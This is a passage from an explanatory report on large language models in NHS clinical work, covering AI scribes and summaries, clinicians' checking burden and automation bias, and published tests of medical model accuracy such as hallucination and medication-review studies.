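# Large language models in NHS clinical work: checking burden, over-trust and safety assurance

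## AI tools in NHS care and the clinician's check

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to an input. Staff of the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's publicly funded health system, use LLM products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and more specialised medical tools, to write up consultations, draft letters, summarise records and get suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. All of these products make mistakes, and the main safeguard is that a clinician reads and corrects the output before using it.

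Several public bodies influence the use of AI in NHS care. NHS England oversees the health service in England and issues national guidance on AI tools. Trusts run the hospitals and most ambulance, mental health and community services, and they choose their own software. Integrated care boards plan and pay for care across an area, including general practice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, which include some software. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, GP practices and other providers in England. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety problems to learn from them, without assigning blame.

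In July 2026 the head of technology at NHS England and the head of the MHRA wrote to trusts and integrated care boards about AI note-taking. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), leaves the person using the tool responsible for reviewing, validating and approving its output.

### One consultation

In one ordinary example, a 62-year-old woman tells her GP that her ankles have swollen since she began a new blood pressure tablet a month ago. The GP is using an ambient scribe, also called ambient voice technology (AVT) in NHS documents, which records the consultation and drafts the note or letter. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and an LLM condenses the transcript into a note under the usual headings of history, examination and plan. The LLM also proposes clinical codes, the standard labels under which NHS computers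 file symptoms and diagnoses, and drafts a referral letter to the hospital. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists all these functions and adds that some products write into the health record or suggest follow-up tasks.

The GP reads the draft, corrects any errors and approves it. The text then becomes the record of the appointment, and the next doctor to see the patient will usually have no other account of what the GP and patient said.

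Verification means comparing an AI output with the consultation, the record or medical knowledge before using it. The product partly determines what the GP can compare the draft with. The GP can use their own memory, although it is less reliable at the end of a morning's appointments than straight after the patient has left, and the transcript may not be available. NHS England tells buyers to ask whether users can still review the transcript once the note has appeared, whether they can review the proposed codes, and how long the supplier keeps the audio. If a product discards both the transcript and the audio, the GP can check what was said only from memory.

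### Drafting, summarising and advising

The scribe in this example drafts text from a conversation. The clinician was present, so he or she checks the draft against what they have just heard.

Summarising an existing record is a different job, because the clinician may never have read that record. A GP might ask for a one-page timeline of a new patient's history, or a hospital doctor for the main events of a three-week admission. To find out whether the summary has left out something important, they would have to read the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

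When the tool advises on diagnosis or treatment, it is used as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice or information about a particular patient. A GP might type in a patient's symptoms and ask what could explain them. No document can settle whether the answer is right, so the GP has to judge it against medical knowledge, and gaps in their own knowledge may be why they asked. It may take weeks for the patient's illness to show whether the judgement was correct.

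One product can serve more than one of these purposes. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked GPs to describe in their own words what they used a scribe for. Of the 216 current users who answered, 20 (9%) mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms, listing possible diagnoses or cross-checking a management plan. NHS England anticipates such use, because many scribes accept free-text instructions and a user can unintentionally obtain an output beyond the product's intended purpose. The distinction also matters legally, because the MHRA does not apply medical device rules to some tools that only draft and summarise, but does apply them to tools intended to support diagnosis or treatment.

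### Where the errors come from

An LLM generates text one fragment at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely each fragment in its vocabulary is to come next, given the input and the text so far. The software adds one of the likely fragments to the text and repeats the calculation. The model learns these probabilities through training, first on enormous quantities of existing writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Most sentences it produces in a clinical note are correct, because the transcript makes the correct continuation the likely one. But the basic procedure has no separate step that checks each finished statement against the transcript.

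A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source material does not support. Suppose the GP examined the patient's ankles but never asked about her breathing. Notes about swollen ankles very often include a line such as "no chest pain or breathlessness", so a language model may add that line even if nobody said it. The note would then record that the patient was not breathless, although the GP had not asked. This matters because breathlessness with swollen ankles can indicate heart failure.

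An omission is a relevant fact in the source material that the output leaves out. For example, the patient mentions as she leaves that she has been taking ibuprofen for her knee. This is directly relevant to her problem because ibuprofen can cause fluid retention and raise blood pressure. But a summary has to drop most of a ten-minute conversation, and a passing comment about a knee looks much like the small talk it should leave out.

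Other errors begin earlier, in speech recognition. Derksen and colleagues cite clinicians' reports that AI scribes had confused "did" with "did not". The LLM then works from a false transcript, so its note can match the transcript and still be wrong about the patient.

An AI scribe can reverse a clinical finding by leaving out one word. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Chandelier (2026), a member of an online forum, reproduced a press report of one such case, publicised by the patient body Healthwatch England. The scribe's summary of a hospital consultation recorded that a woman had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. The entry for her scan should have read "null demyelination", meaning that she had none. The patient, herself a health professional, spotted the mistake and queried it.

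Nothing in the wording of that summary would have alerted a reader. A tired doctor's errors often leave visible signs, such as an unreadable abbreviation or an unfinished sentence. An LLM's training leads it to use the same grammar and clinical register in every sentence, supported or not, so readers cannot judge accuracy from the quality of the writing. Omissions are even harder to notice because there is no text to look wrong. To find either kind of error, a reader has to go back to the source or remember it well.

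### What staff use in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from general practice. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 UK GPs, conducted through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. Just over half (52%) said they used generative AI, which includes LLMs, in clinical practice. The same team's earlier surveys found 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The table shows the tasks the 522 users reported; each user could name several. The right-hand column shows the counts recalculated as a share of all respondents.

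| Task | Share of the 522 users | Share of all 1,004 GPs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 51% | 27% |
| Notes drafted live during the consultation | 41% | 21% |
| Referrals | 31% | 16% |
| Notes drafted or edited afterwards | 30% | 16% |
| Possible diagnoses | 28% | 14% |
| Treatment options | 27% | 14% |
| Summaries or timelines of earlier records | 12% | 6% |

Drafting is the most common use. Advice comes next, and about one GP in seven used an LLM to suggest possible diagnoses. Among GPs who used LLMs, 47% of locums, who fill in at practices for short periods, did this, compared with 21% of the partners who own and run practices. Summarising records was the least common of the three uses among GPs. In hospitals, paper notes are one obstacle to summarising. BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* reports that 145 of 184 trusts in England still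 wrote at least some clinical notes by hand, and someone must scan or type these before a program can summarise them.

Estimates for scribes alone vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 GPs used one in August 2025. Derksen and colleagues found 40% among 598 GPs in September and October. Differences in recruitment may explain the gap, since use could hardly have grown that much in a few weeks. Derksen and colleagues used a market research company, and nearly three quarters of their respondents were under 45. The August survey ran on Doctors.net.uk, and fewer than half of its respondents were 45 or younger. Neither group was a random sample of GPs. The 21% who reported live note-drafting in January 2026 came from the same network as the August respondents, so the rise from 14% suggests real growth over those five months. About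 a fifth is therefore the safer estimate for the start of 2026, and the share has probably risen since.

Even a rough estimate is hard to give for hospitals. In March, a health minister answered a parliamentary question about AI note-taking by saying that hospitals were "increasingly using" such tools, but gave no number (Merron, 2026, *Hospitals*). Think Digital Partners (2026) reported in February that Barts Health, Imperial College Healthcare and Milton Keynes University Hospital were extending their use of a scribe from the software company Oracle after trials, with clinicians approving each draft.

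*RCP view on digital and AI* (Royal College of Physicians, 2026) reports a 2025 poll of hospital physicians, with 571 replies, in which 16% used AI tools daily, 15% weekly and 30% never. The question covered all kinds of AI, not only LLMs. TechRadar's *Patients are ready for this* (August 2026) gives a much higher figure, 90% of NHS staff, from a survey by Heidi. Heidi sells the scribe that GPs name most often, so it has an interest in a high number.

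Prescribing with a scribe's help is still rare. Eight of the 216 GPs who described their use to Derksen and colleagues mentioned it. In its July 2026 letter, NHS England treats ordering medicines and tests through a scribe as a likely feature of later products.

### Approved and unapproved tools

In a 2025 poll of more than 2,100 GPs, roughly one in seven used at least one AI tool that their practice had not supplied. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that 13% used AI provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, which covers the same research, found that 70% of GPs with self-obtained tools worried about clinical errors, a similar share to those using tools their practice had selected.

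By January 2026 ChatGPT was the most widely used AI product. Blease and colleagues found that two thirds of the GPs who used AI named it, or 35% of all the GPs who replied. They did not ask whether anyone had approved its use, so the survey shows only that at most 35% of respondents used ChatGPT without approval.

Word of mouth also often mattered more than official approval in the choice of scribes. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 63% of current users had picked their product on a colleague's recommendation, and 26% said that their practice had commissioned it. NHS England had written to GPs in June 2025 asking them not to use scribes that failed its standards, yet only 12 of 136 former users gave an official request as a reason for stopping. NHS England's guidance now tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

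Official supply has since begun to catch up with unofficial use. In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of 19 scribe suppliers that certify their own compliance with its standards. National support for scribes will start in outpatient clinics. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reported in July that a large part of the workforce was due to get a general-purpose assistant. A clinician using a general chatbot is therefore no longer necessarily doing so unofficially. Where the use is unofficial, though, no organisation has assessed the tool for that purpose, and the clinician's own check may be the only one.

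### The question about the check

The July 2026 letter that makes users responsible for checking also asks boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, over other available evidence. This over-trust weakens the check the letter relies on.

The strength of the check depends on the detection rate, the share of errors in AI output that the checking clinician notices. An error that remains after approval is a residual error. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in ten contains an error that matters and that GPs notice seven in ten of these. Three in every hundred signed notes would then contain a residual error. About two thirds of the scribe users in the August 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues saw 26 or more patients a day. At 26 patients a day, a GP who used the scribe for everyone would sign about four faulty notes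 in a five-day week.

Checking a note and correcting any errors also takes the clinician's time and attention, which is called the verification burden. At one minute per note, checking would take 26 minutes over the same day. Pharmacy Business' *NHS wants doctors to use AI notetaking tools during consultations* puts the saving from scribes at up to two or three minutes a consultation. A minute's checking would use up a third to a half of that, unless the figure already allows for it. In November 2026 Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, the page of an NHS programme that helps organisations adopt scribes, still described their impact on cost and safety as "not well understood". How many of the errors does a clinician's check catch, and how long does it take?

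## Why checking takes time and misses errors

Two formulas connect what a check costs with what it achieves:

Net time saved = writing time − (reviewing time + correcting time)

Residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Writing time is the time the clinician would have needed to write the document without the tool. The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error, counting one error per faulty draft. The second formula assumes that clinicians correct every error they notice. Reviewing time in the first formula and the detection rate in the second are linked, because a clinician who reads faster usually finds fewer errors.

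### Ten thousand notes

The numbers in this example are invented. Writing a note takes 6 minutes. Checking an AI draft carefully takes 2 minutes, and skimming it takes half a minute. One draft in twenty (5%) contains a serious error. A careful check finds 80% of these errors and a skim finds 30%. Correcting each error found takes 1 minute. For 10,000 notes, 500 of which have a serious error in the draft, the two methods compare as follows.

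| Per 10,000 notes | Careful check | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time avoided | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Reviewing time | 333 hours | 83 hours |
| Correcting time | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Net time saved | 660 hours | 914 hours |
| Serious errors corrected | 400 | 150 |
| Serious errors left in signed notes | 100 | 350 |

Clinicians who skim save about 254 more hours than those who check carefully, but they sign 250 more notes with a serious error, roughly one for every hour gained. A practice that measured only time would rate skimming as the better habit. It would see the time saved within a week, but would not know about the extra errors until they affected a patient or somebody reread the notes. Skimming is therefore less safe than careful checking. However, clinicians also make errors in notes they write themselves, so neither the 100 serious errors left after careful checking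 nor the 350 left after skimming shows that the tool has made care less safe than before.

A more accurate model makes both skimming and careful checking safer, but it makes careful checking harder to justify. If only 0.5% of drafts held a serious error, skimming would leave 35 errors per 10,000 notes, fewer than careful checking left at the old error rate. But each additional error found by careful checking would take about ten hours of reviewing, up from one hour.

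*AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which concerns readers of scientific papers, gives a general rule for deciding whether to check a model's output. Let ρ be the probability that the output is right, c the burden of checking it and D the harm from relying on it when it is wrong. Checking is better than trusting only while ρ is below 1 − c/D. If a check takes 2 minutes and a mistake takes 100 minutes to put right, checking stops being worthwhile once the output is right more than 98% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every error, and a less reliable check stops being worthwhile at a lower ρ. In medicine, the clinician spends the time checking but most of the harm from an error falls on the patient, so a hurried clinician who considered only his or her own burden would give up checking too early.

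The length of a draft is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), also about research, relates the time needed to the novelty of the output, the evidence available, the reader's expertise and the consequences of relying on the output. The same factors matter in a clinic. A doctor who heard a patient describe how her ankles swelled can check a long paragraph about it in one reading, but may have to open the medicines list, the last hospital letter and the latest kidney tests to confirm the three words "Continue current dose".

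### Commission and omission errors

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two mistakes that over-trust can produce. A user makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, and an omission error by missing a problem that the machine did not flag. An omission in an AI draft is different from an omission error, but can lead to one. If a scribe leaves the ibuprofen out of the note about the woman with swollen ankles, the next doctor may fail to stop the drug.

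Commission errors happen in ordinary practice with much older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

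*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports an experiment in which both kinds of error were possible. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia worked through lists of three or eight medicines, one of which would have been dangerous for the patient described. The software flagged the dangerous medicine in some scenarios, missed it and flagged a safe one in others, and was switched off in the rest. It used conventional drug alerts, not an LLM. The students could open a drug reference at any point, and the researchers had told them that the alerts might be wrong and that the reference should settle any disagreement.

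The students checked less when the software was on. In scenarios where they used the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct alerts. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when there was no software. With faulty alerts, students who did not open the entry missed the danger more often.

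Some students missed the dangerous medicine even after opening the entry that would have revealed it. This happened to 46% of participants with faulty alerts and 35% with no alerts, so much of the failure had nothing to do with the software. These students had the information on the screen but did not take it in, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

The researchers think reduced checking very likely caused the additional errors. However, the experiment varied the alerts and let the students decide how much to check, so less careful students may have both checked less and made more errors. The students also had some reason to rely on the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the same experiment, found that correct alerts dramatically reduced prescribing errors.

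### Why attention lapses

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why people supervise machines badly, draws on industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then ask that operator to watch for the machine's failures. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". A clinician can likewise press an approval button under an AI draft without having read the text.

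The half-hour limit has no direct equivalent in a GP surgery, because between drafts a GP talks to patients, examines them and makes decisions rather than watching a dial. Another of Bainbridge's points applies more closely. She argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the person monitoring it has no standard for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. A GP who asks an LLM for possible diagnoses because a case is puzzling faces the same problem.

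Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains both problems mainly through attention. It found that complacency, the poor monitoring of automated systems, occurs when other tasks compete for the user's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The review predates LLMs, but it gives little reason to expect that a letter reminding clinicians to check would help much.

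Automation bias can occur even when people are doing only one task, as doctors often are when they check a draft. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, included 40 studies, six of them in health care. They compared the health care literature with older automation research, where the prevailing view was that the bias needs multitasking. They found the bias in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and when verification complexity was high, meaning the machine's output took a lot of mental work to check. They suggested that cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, drives the bias, because people with too much to think about accept the machine's answer.

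A later analysis of the prescribing experiment found instead that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower cognitive load than those who did not. One reading is that they found the task easy because they had left the work to the software. Low effort would then be a sign of over-trust, and overload could still have caused that over-trust in the first place. The evidence does not settle the matter. Few of the studies in Lyell and Coiera's review tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) judged that the evidence of harm from relying on AI still came from single or weakly designed studies, too few to show how large or lasting the effect is.

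*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that automation bias is strongest in ambiguous or uncommon cases, under time pressure, and when accepting the output is the default on screen. An NHS trust cannot do much about ambiguous cases, but it can choose a product that shows the transcript beside the draft.

### Rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first laboratory study of this, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same effect in searches of mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and airport baggage scans. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a tenth of images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual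 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three: people stop searching sooner, they need more convincing before they call something a target, and the target's features draw their eyes less strongly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested another explanation, mind wandering. In their data, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference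 between the groups. It might also explain why making people wait before they answer does not solve the problem, since extra time does not help someone who is thinking about something else.

If clinicians reading AI drafts behave in the same way, the detection rate in the second formula falls as the model improves. Suppose a new model halves the share of drafts with a serious error, from 5% to 2.5%, but the careful check now finds only 60% of these errors instead of 80%, because clinicians see them so rarely. The residual error rate stays at 1%, because the drop in detection cancels out the model's improvement.

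The size of that fall is invented, and the laboratory results can't be used to estimate the real one. Someone searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, but a clinician doesn't know in advance what the next error will look like. Reading prose also differs from scanning shapes, and a doctor has far more at stake than a paid volunteer. An effect in the same direction is still plausible for AI drafts, especially because trained radiologists show it too.

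One remedy that has had some success is adding cases with known answers. Becker and colleagues gave students 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a target, and added 50 whose answers the students learned straight after responding. With these additions, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. A second experiment used two different targets, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the added displays. This suggests that planting wrong doses in draft clinical notes would train clinicians to find wrong doses but do little to help them notice omitted allergies. Bainbridge warned against the related idea of making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids this problem by projecting fictitious weapons onto the scans and telling screeners, immediately after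 they spot one, that it was not real.

### Facts missing from the draft

A clinician can look for false statements by working through the draft and checking each one, for example by asking whether the patient really said what is recorded or whether anyone carried out the examination described. A note with fifteen statements needs fifteen checks, after which the search for false statements is complete.

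To find an omission, the clinician has to go back over everything the patient said, decide whether each item matters, and then look for it in the draft. A ten-minute conversation can easily run to more than a thousand words. In the note about the swollen ankles, the GP can see the false line "no chest pain or breathlessness" and question it. But nothing in the note prompts her to think of ibuprofen, so she has to recall it unaided, and people recall a fact less reliably than they recognise one put in front of them. She also cannot tell when she has finished checking, because she may have forgotten a remark without knowing it.

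Some omissions are correct, and two competent GPs may disagree about whether a note on an ankle problem should mention a sore knee. Researchers who measure detection rates therefore have to decide which missing facts count as errors and report omissions separately from false statements.

A missing fact can also reassure the reader. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. When a summary of a hospital record lists no drug allergies, it reassures the reader in much the same way, whether the patient has none or the model has left one out.

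### When clinician and model make the same mistakes

A clinician who is highly accurate overall can still be a poor check on a particular model, because the detection rate depends on how the clinician performs on the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose, in another invented example, that the model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and the clinician, working alone, would also get 10 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the clinician would be wrong on about one of the model's ten errors and could correct the other nine. If they got the same ten cases wrong, the clinician would correct none of them.

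Doctors and models are likely to make some of the same errors. A disease with unusual symptoms can mislead both a doctor and a model trained on medical writing. If the record lacks a crucial test result, neither has it. A GP who asks a model for advice cannot notice a gap in their own knowledge if the model has the same gap.

Seeing the model's answer can make checkers more likely to share its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions for which the system relied on human judgement because confidence in the AI answer was low. The model had 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the questions it had right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it had wrong. Participants who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The questions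 were not clinical, and the researchers had picked out hard ones, so the proportions do not carry over to medicine.

A second reader is an obvious but limited safeguard. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling examples, some of a rare kind. Combining several people's judgements reduced the share of misses in most conditions. It failed in one condition where the rare kind made up 10% of examples, because individuals there already missed more than half of them, so a majority vote would usually miss them too. Clinics don't need a majority vote, since one reader's objection is enough to stop a letter, but a second reader still adds most when they miss different errors from the first.

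### Checking straight after the consultation

Defenders of the clinician's check can reply that much of this theory concerns people who watch from outside, whereas a GP who has just led a consultation already knows what the note should say. Bainbridge's account supports them. She wrote that plant operators would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They carried in their heads a set of conclusions and predictions about the process, which takes time to build up and which a person who only monitors the plant does not have. Paradoxically, she argued, automation leaves people with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". A GP who has taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the treatment has been in control throughout.

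Checking a short note straight away can therefore be quick and effective. If the draft says to continue a tablet that the GP has just stopped, the contradiction is obvious. Checking is less reliable for details that played no part in the decision, because GPs remember the diagnosis and plan better than an exact dose or a remark made at the door. Plausible negative findings are also hard to check, because the GP has to remember not having asked about breathlessness to reject "no breathlessness".

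Clinicians check a scribe's note against their memory of the appointment, which fades over a morning's appointments and may be weaker when a scribe writes the note. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, points out that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it, so clinicians who use scribes may recall patients' details less well than if they had written the notes themselves. But a doctor who is not typing may listen more closely, which could improve recall, and theory alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

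None of this helps a clinician who was not there, or who asks for a summary of a record they have never read. Suppose that reading a record takes 20 minutes and writing the summary takes 5. Checking an AI summary in full still means reading the record, so the tool can save at most 5 of the 25 minutes. A clinician who saves 20 minutes has left most of the record unread and is trusting the model to have found whatever mattered.

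## Tests of AI output on its own

Most published tests of medical LLMs measure how many errors a clinician would have to catch by scoring the output before any clinician has used it. They can supply the error rate in the second formula, for one model on one set of cases. They cannot supply a detection rate or a reviewing time, because nobody reviews and signs the output as they would at work. They also cannot measure harm, because nobody treats a patient based on the output.

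### Exams, rubrics and sentence checks

The easiest way to test a model is to give it multiple-choice questions like those in medical school exams and have a program check its answers against the key. LLMs now score close to full marks, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by staff of the company Atman Labs and clinicians from the NHS and elsewhere. The article cites a review of 519 LLM evaluations published up to early 2024, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

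In an exam question, the examiner has already picked out the facts that matter, which is part of a doctor's work. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 members of the public and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). When given the full written scenario, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time. When people worked through the scenarios by chatting with the models, the figure was below 34.5%. A GP would choose what to type better than a layperson, but might still leave out a detail that an examiner would have included.

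Marking only the final answer also leaves the steps before it unchecked. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported that 21 LLMs were good at reaching the final diagnosis in published cases but failed to list plausible alternatives properly more than 80% of the time.

Longer answers need a marking scheme, or rubric. Physicians list what a good answer to a case should contain, give each item a number of points, and may deduct points for dangerous advice. A rubric for the woman with swollen ankles might give 4 points for naming the new tablet as the likely cause, 3 for asking whether she is breathless and 3 for saying when she should come back. An answer that left out only the question about breathlessness would score 7 out of 10, the same as one that left out only when to come back, although not asking about breathlessness could mean missing heart failure.

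OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a rubric test, in April 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on it, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the test and the product that scored highest. About a third of the examples came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, so the scores don't measure error rates on everyday questions.

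Marking free text is slow, so researchers often have another LLM apply the rubric. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five sets of cases, and no model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On one set, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini agreed with them 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28–30% of the time. The same answers can therefore receive different scores depending on which model grades them.

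Reviewers can check notes and summaries by comparing each sentence with the source. The results depend heavily on whether they count single statements or whole texts, as they do when experts check answers to medical questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had experts judge answers from GPT-4o, which could cite passages from the medical literature. Between 95% and 97% of the single statements that cited a retrieved passage were factual, but only 62% of whole answers were. The answers averaged about 20 statements, and one false statement can make a whole answer inaccurate. Experts also disagreed about what was factual, with agreement of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

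### The Tortus study of consultation notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues applied sentence-by-sentence checking to GP consultations. All worked for Tortus, a UK company that sells an ambient scribe.

The researchers took 25 transcripts from a public collection of mock GP consultations and had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write a note from each. They repeated this with changes to the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) or to the steps around it, for a total of 18 experiments and 450 notes. Two doctors labelled hallucinations by comparing every sentence of each note with the transcript, and omissions by looking in the note for each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior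 clinician settled disagreements between the two doctors. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

With an average of 29 sentences per note, a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences amounted to nearly one major hallucination for every five notes. Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. This is true of any single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and readers find omissions harder to notice.

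Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% negated a relevant fact from the consultation, in the same way that the missing "null" reversed the finding in the scan summary. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues should do next.

These rates average over 18 set-ups of very different quality, so they do not describe any one product. In one comparison, the team rewrote the style instructions, telling the model among other things to include every important negative finding and always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. When the team had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A supplier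 can therefore change the error rate several times over by editing instructions that the clinician may never see, without changing the model.

The improvements are less certain than the deterioration. A fall from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. The team also revised its prompts repeatedly on the same 25 consultations, so the best prompts may work less well on new patients. The test used ready-made transcripts, so it left out the speech recognition errors that a scribe makes in a real surgery.

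Asgari and colleagues described their best results as better than human performance, citing earlier work that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own comparison was less clear, because clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

The paper declares no competing interests, although it states that all its authors were Tortus employees. Marketing material for NHS chief clinical information officers reprints Asgari and colleagues' article and promotes Tortus as the first scribe supplier to publish such a system. The doctors' labels may still be right, but Tortus wrote the prompts and its senior clinicians settled disagreements about the labels.

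*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47%, the Tortus figure, to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies. Only two of the teams had tested their model on data from another institution or population, and only one had analysed the risk to patients.

### Medication reviews in Cheshire and Merseyside

Another research team tested an LLM on real patient records, which are less tidy than mock consultations. The records came from NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, an integrated care board whose database covered 2,125,549 adults. Of the 300 patients the team selected, 100 had matched a known prescribing hazard, such as an anti-inflammatory drug for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another 100 were similarly complex but had no such match, and the team picked the remaining 100 at random from patients without a match. After the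 team excluded records with poor or insufficient data, 277 patients remained.

The system ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's coded record but not the free-text notes, then listed any problems with the medicines and proposed an action. One clinician graded the results.

The system flagged all 206 patients who the clinician judged had a problem needing action (100% sensitivity), and correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71 (83.1% specificity). The results were much worse when the clinician assessed what the system had written. It had identified all the problems correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and had proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, the system was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

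The same model had scored 57.6% on HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier rubric test of health conversations, close to the 59.8% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model. An NHS buyer could not have predicted the 46.9% from that score, because the HealthBench figure is based on rubric points and the 46.9% is a share of patients.

The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Number |
|---|---|
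| Acting confidently when the uncertainty called for more information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without allowing for the individual patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how UK health care works in practice | 30 |
| Getting a fact about a drug or guideline wrong | 25 |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it | 23 |

Looking up a drug reference would clearly fix only the 25 factual errors, 14% of the total. The rest were failures of context. One concerned a 56-year-old woman prescribed both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The system treated them as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet provides, so the advice would have cut it by a third. The researchers had tried to prevent this mistake by explaining in the system's instructions that doctors often combine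 prescriptions to reach a dose.

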